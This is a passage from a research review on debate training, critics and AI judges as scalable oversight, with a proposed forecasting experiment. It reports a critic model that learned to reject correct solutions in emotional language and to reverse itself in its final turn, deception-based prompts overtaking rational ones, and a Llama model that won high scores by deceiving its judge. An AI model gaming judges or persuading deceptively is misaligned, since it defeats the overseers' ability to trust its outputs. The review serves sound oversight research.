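In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. With the weaker judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In some debates, it agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final turn. The stronger judge also grew more likely to reject correct solutions, but more gradually.

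The generator could still improve because training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a harsh critic reduces the judge's acceptance rate to 20% for right solutions and 5% for wrong ones. A right solution still tends to score above the average, so the generator still learns to produce right solutions. If the critic brings both rates down to 5%, the rewards no longer favour right solutions, and the generator learns nothing useful from them. Judges can therefore make many more mistakes without harming the generator, as long as they still accept right solutions more often than wrong ones.

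Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no reward for honesty and spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both agents give their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues instead blame the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

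Neither explanation is complete. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic also gained from every rejection and spoke last, yet the judge's performance remained stable. The length of the critiques may explain more. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, several times the 50 to 150 words allowed by Kenton and colleagues. Without tight limits, the DeepMind critics also came to dominate the judge. The two studies also used different judges, and Wells and colleagues ran each arrangement only once. Testing both judges on the same problems with several word limits would help separate these causes.

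### Training on criticism with the right answer as the reward

A generator can also learn from criticism without having to persuade anyone. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) first trained a verifier to explain faults in solutions. Faults are easier to find with a correct solution to compare against, so one copy of the model wrote feedback after seeing the correct solution, and another copy learned to produce similar feedback without seeing it.

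The researchers then trained a generator to solve mathematics problems over several rounds, revising its solutions in response to the verifier's feedback. The verifier stayed frozen, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The generator had already trained on these problems with the known answers until it stopped improving.

After the new training, the generator did better even on its first attempt, before receiving any feedback. On problems the original model had solved less than a fifth of the time, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no further gain.

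These results support the idea that a generator can learn from criticism and apply what it has learned when no critic is present. But the quality of the criticism mattered little for first attempts. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from practice at revision, possibly because a generator learns little from ordinary training on a problem when every attempt fails, but revision can produce a success to learn from.

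Better criticism helped more once the generator could use it. After 20 rounds of feedback, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-criticism.

The experiment shows that a generator can benefit from criticism during training when the reward is reliable. It can't show whether training against a critic rewards truth or persuasion, because persuasive mistakes received no reward. Debate training is difficult because the critic has to make an unreliable reward more accurate, and the judge who decides whether it has succeeded is the one both agents are trying to persuade.

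### Rewarding good arguments

Some researchers hope that a model trained to argue well will also judge well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026) tested this on moral dilemmas. They took 156 conflicts between two duties from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both. A small Gemma model then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. The same model compared every pair of arguments, and training favoured the winners.

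| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options appeared in the other order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but no better at questioning what users told it. A larger model's scores of the same responses confirmed that the trained model accepted the user's framing more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict starts from the premise in the prompt because that is easiest. The training did not penalise arguments for accepting a false premise.

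Where people strongly preferred one of two arguments, the judge chose the same one in 93.3% of the cases it could decide. It could apparently recognise good arguments, but this didn't teach the model to make better judgements. The researchers trained each version of one small model only once, and no separate critic attacked the arguments. The experiment therefore shows a danger of rewarding argument quality, but not whether an opponent would have prevented it. The obvious next test would be to add a critic rewarded for exposing false premises.

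Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, are more optimistic about persuasion. They improved the models' debating prompts over 20 generations without changing the models themselves. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the debates were about stories that the judge could not see. One version of the method kept the prompts that won the most debates, while the other kept pairs of prompts that helped the judge find the right answer.

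Selecting for persuasion reduced the gap between accuracy on training and test questions by up to 13.94 percentage points, but the largest reduction came from the smallest model with only three training questions, where a prompt could easily succeed by luck. With 100 questions, the average gap was within about three points of zero for every model and both methods. A small gap also does not mean high accuracy, since a method can do equally badly on both sets.

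In one test, more persuasive prompts tended to produce more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. But the comparison included prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, and these could account for much of the correlation. In another run, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two, so longer optimisation might have favoured deception further. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

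### Testing on answers that arrive later

The DeepMind team hopes to use debate training on tasks that no program can mark. They suggest measuring success there with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this might not be enough, because a stronger judge can share the weakness that the trained model has learned to exploit. They trained a small Llama model with a judge that had learned to imitate the larger gpt-oss-120b. The Llama model then scored highly with gpt-oss-120b itself, but by deceiving it rather than by giving good answers. In a creative-writing test that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

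Questions whose answers become known later would be a better test, such as forecasts of public events, the results of experiments already under way, and whether a published finding will replicate. During training, neither the agents nor the judge could look up the answers, much as nobody can look up the quality of a research plan. Researchers could score the generator once the answers were known. Wells and colleagues mention forecasting questions as a possible extension of their experiments.

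The experiment would train the same generator with a judge alone, with a frozen critic, with a critic that trains alongside it, and with a trained critic followed by a rebuttal. Each setup would get the same amount of computation. The researchers would save a copy of the generator at regular intervals and have every copy answer new questions whose outcomes were not yet known. Scoring the answers later would show whether accuracy lasted or peaked and then fell. The researchers should also record how often the judge accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and have specialists check a sample of the critic's objections.

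Developers would have to fix the word limit and the stopping point in advance. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy collapse when the critic wrote too much because they had the answers. Developers without an answer key would not get that warning. If debate training succeeds only after researchers have used known answers to tune the rules, it may not help with the tasks that need it most.

Evaluating forecasts takes many questions, because a single outcome can't show whether a 70% probability was reasonable. The number depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. With accuracy around 74%, they would need roughly 7,500 separate questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Detecting a ten-point decline after the peak would take only a little over 300, though they would also need to repeat the training several times to rule out a lucky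 run.

If accuracy held steady when the generator trained against a trained critic but fell when it trained with the judge alone, debate training would reward truth even when nobody could check the answers at the time. If the judge's approval rose in both cases while accuracy fell, the critic would only have changed which kind of persuasion succeeded. Accuracy could also rise while the judge's verdicts got worse, as Wells and colleagues found. Developers could then use the generator's answers, but they should not rely on the same critic and judge to decide which ones to trust.
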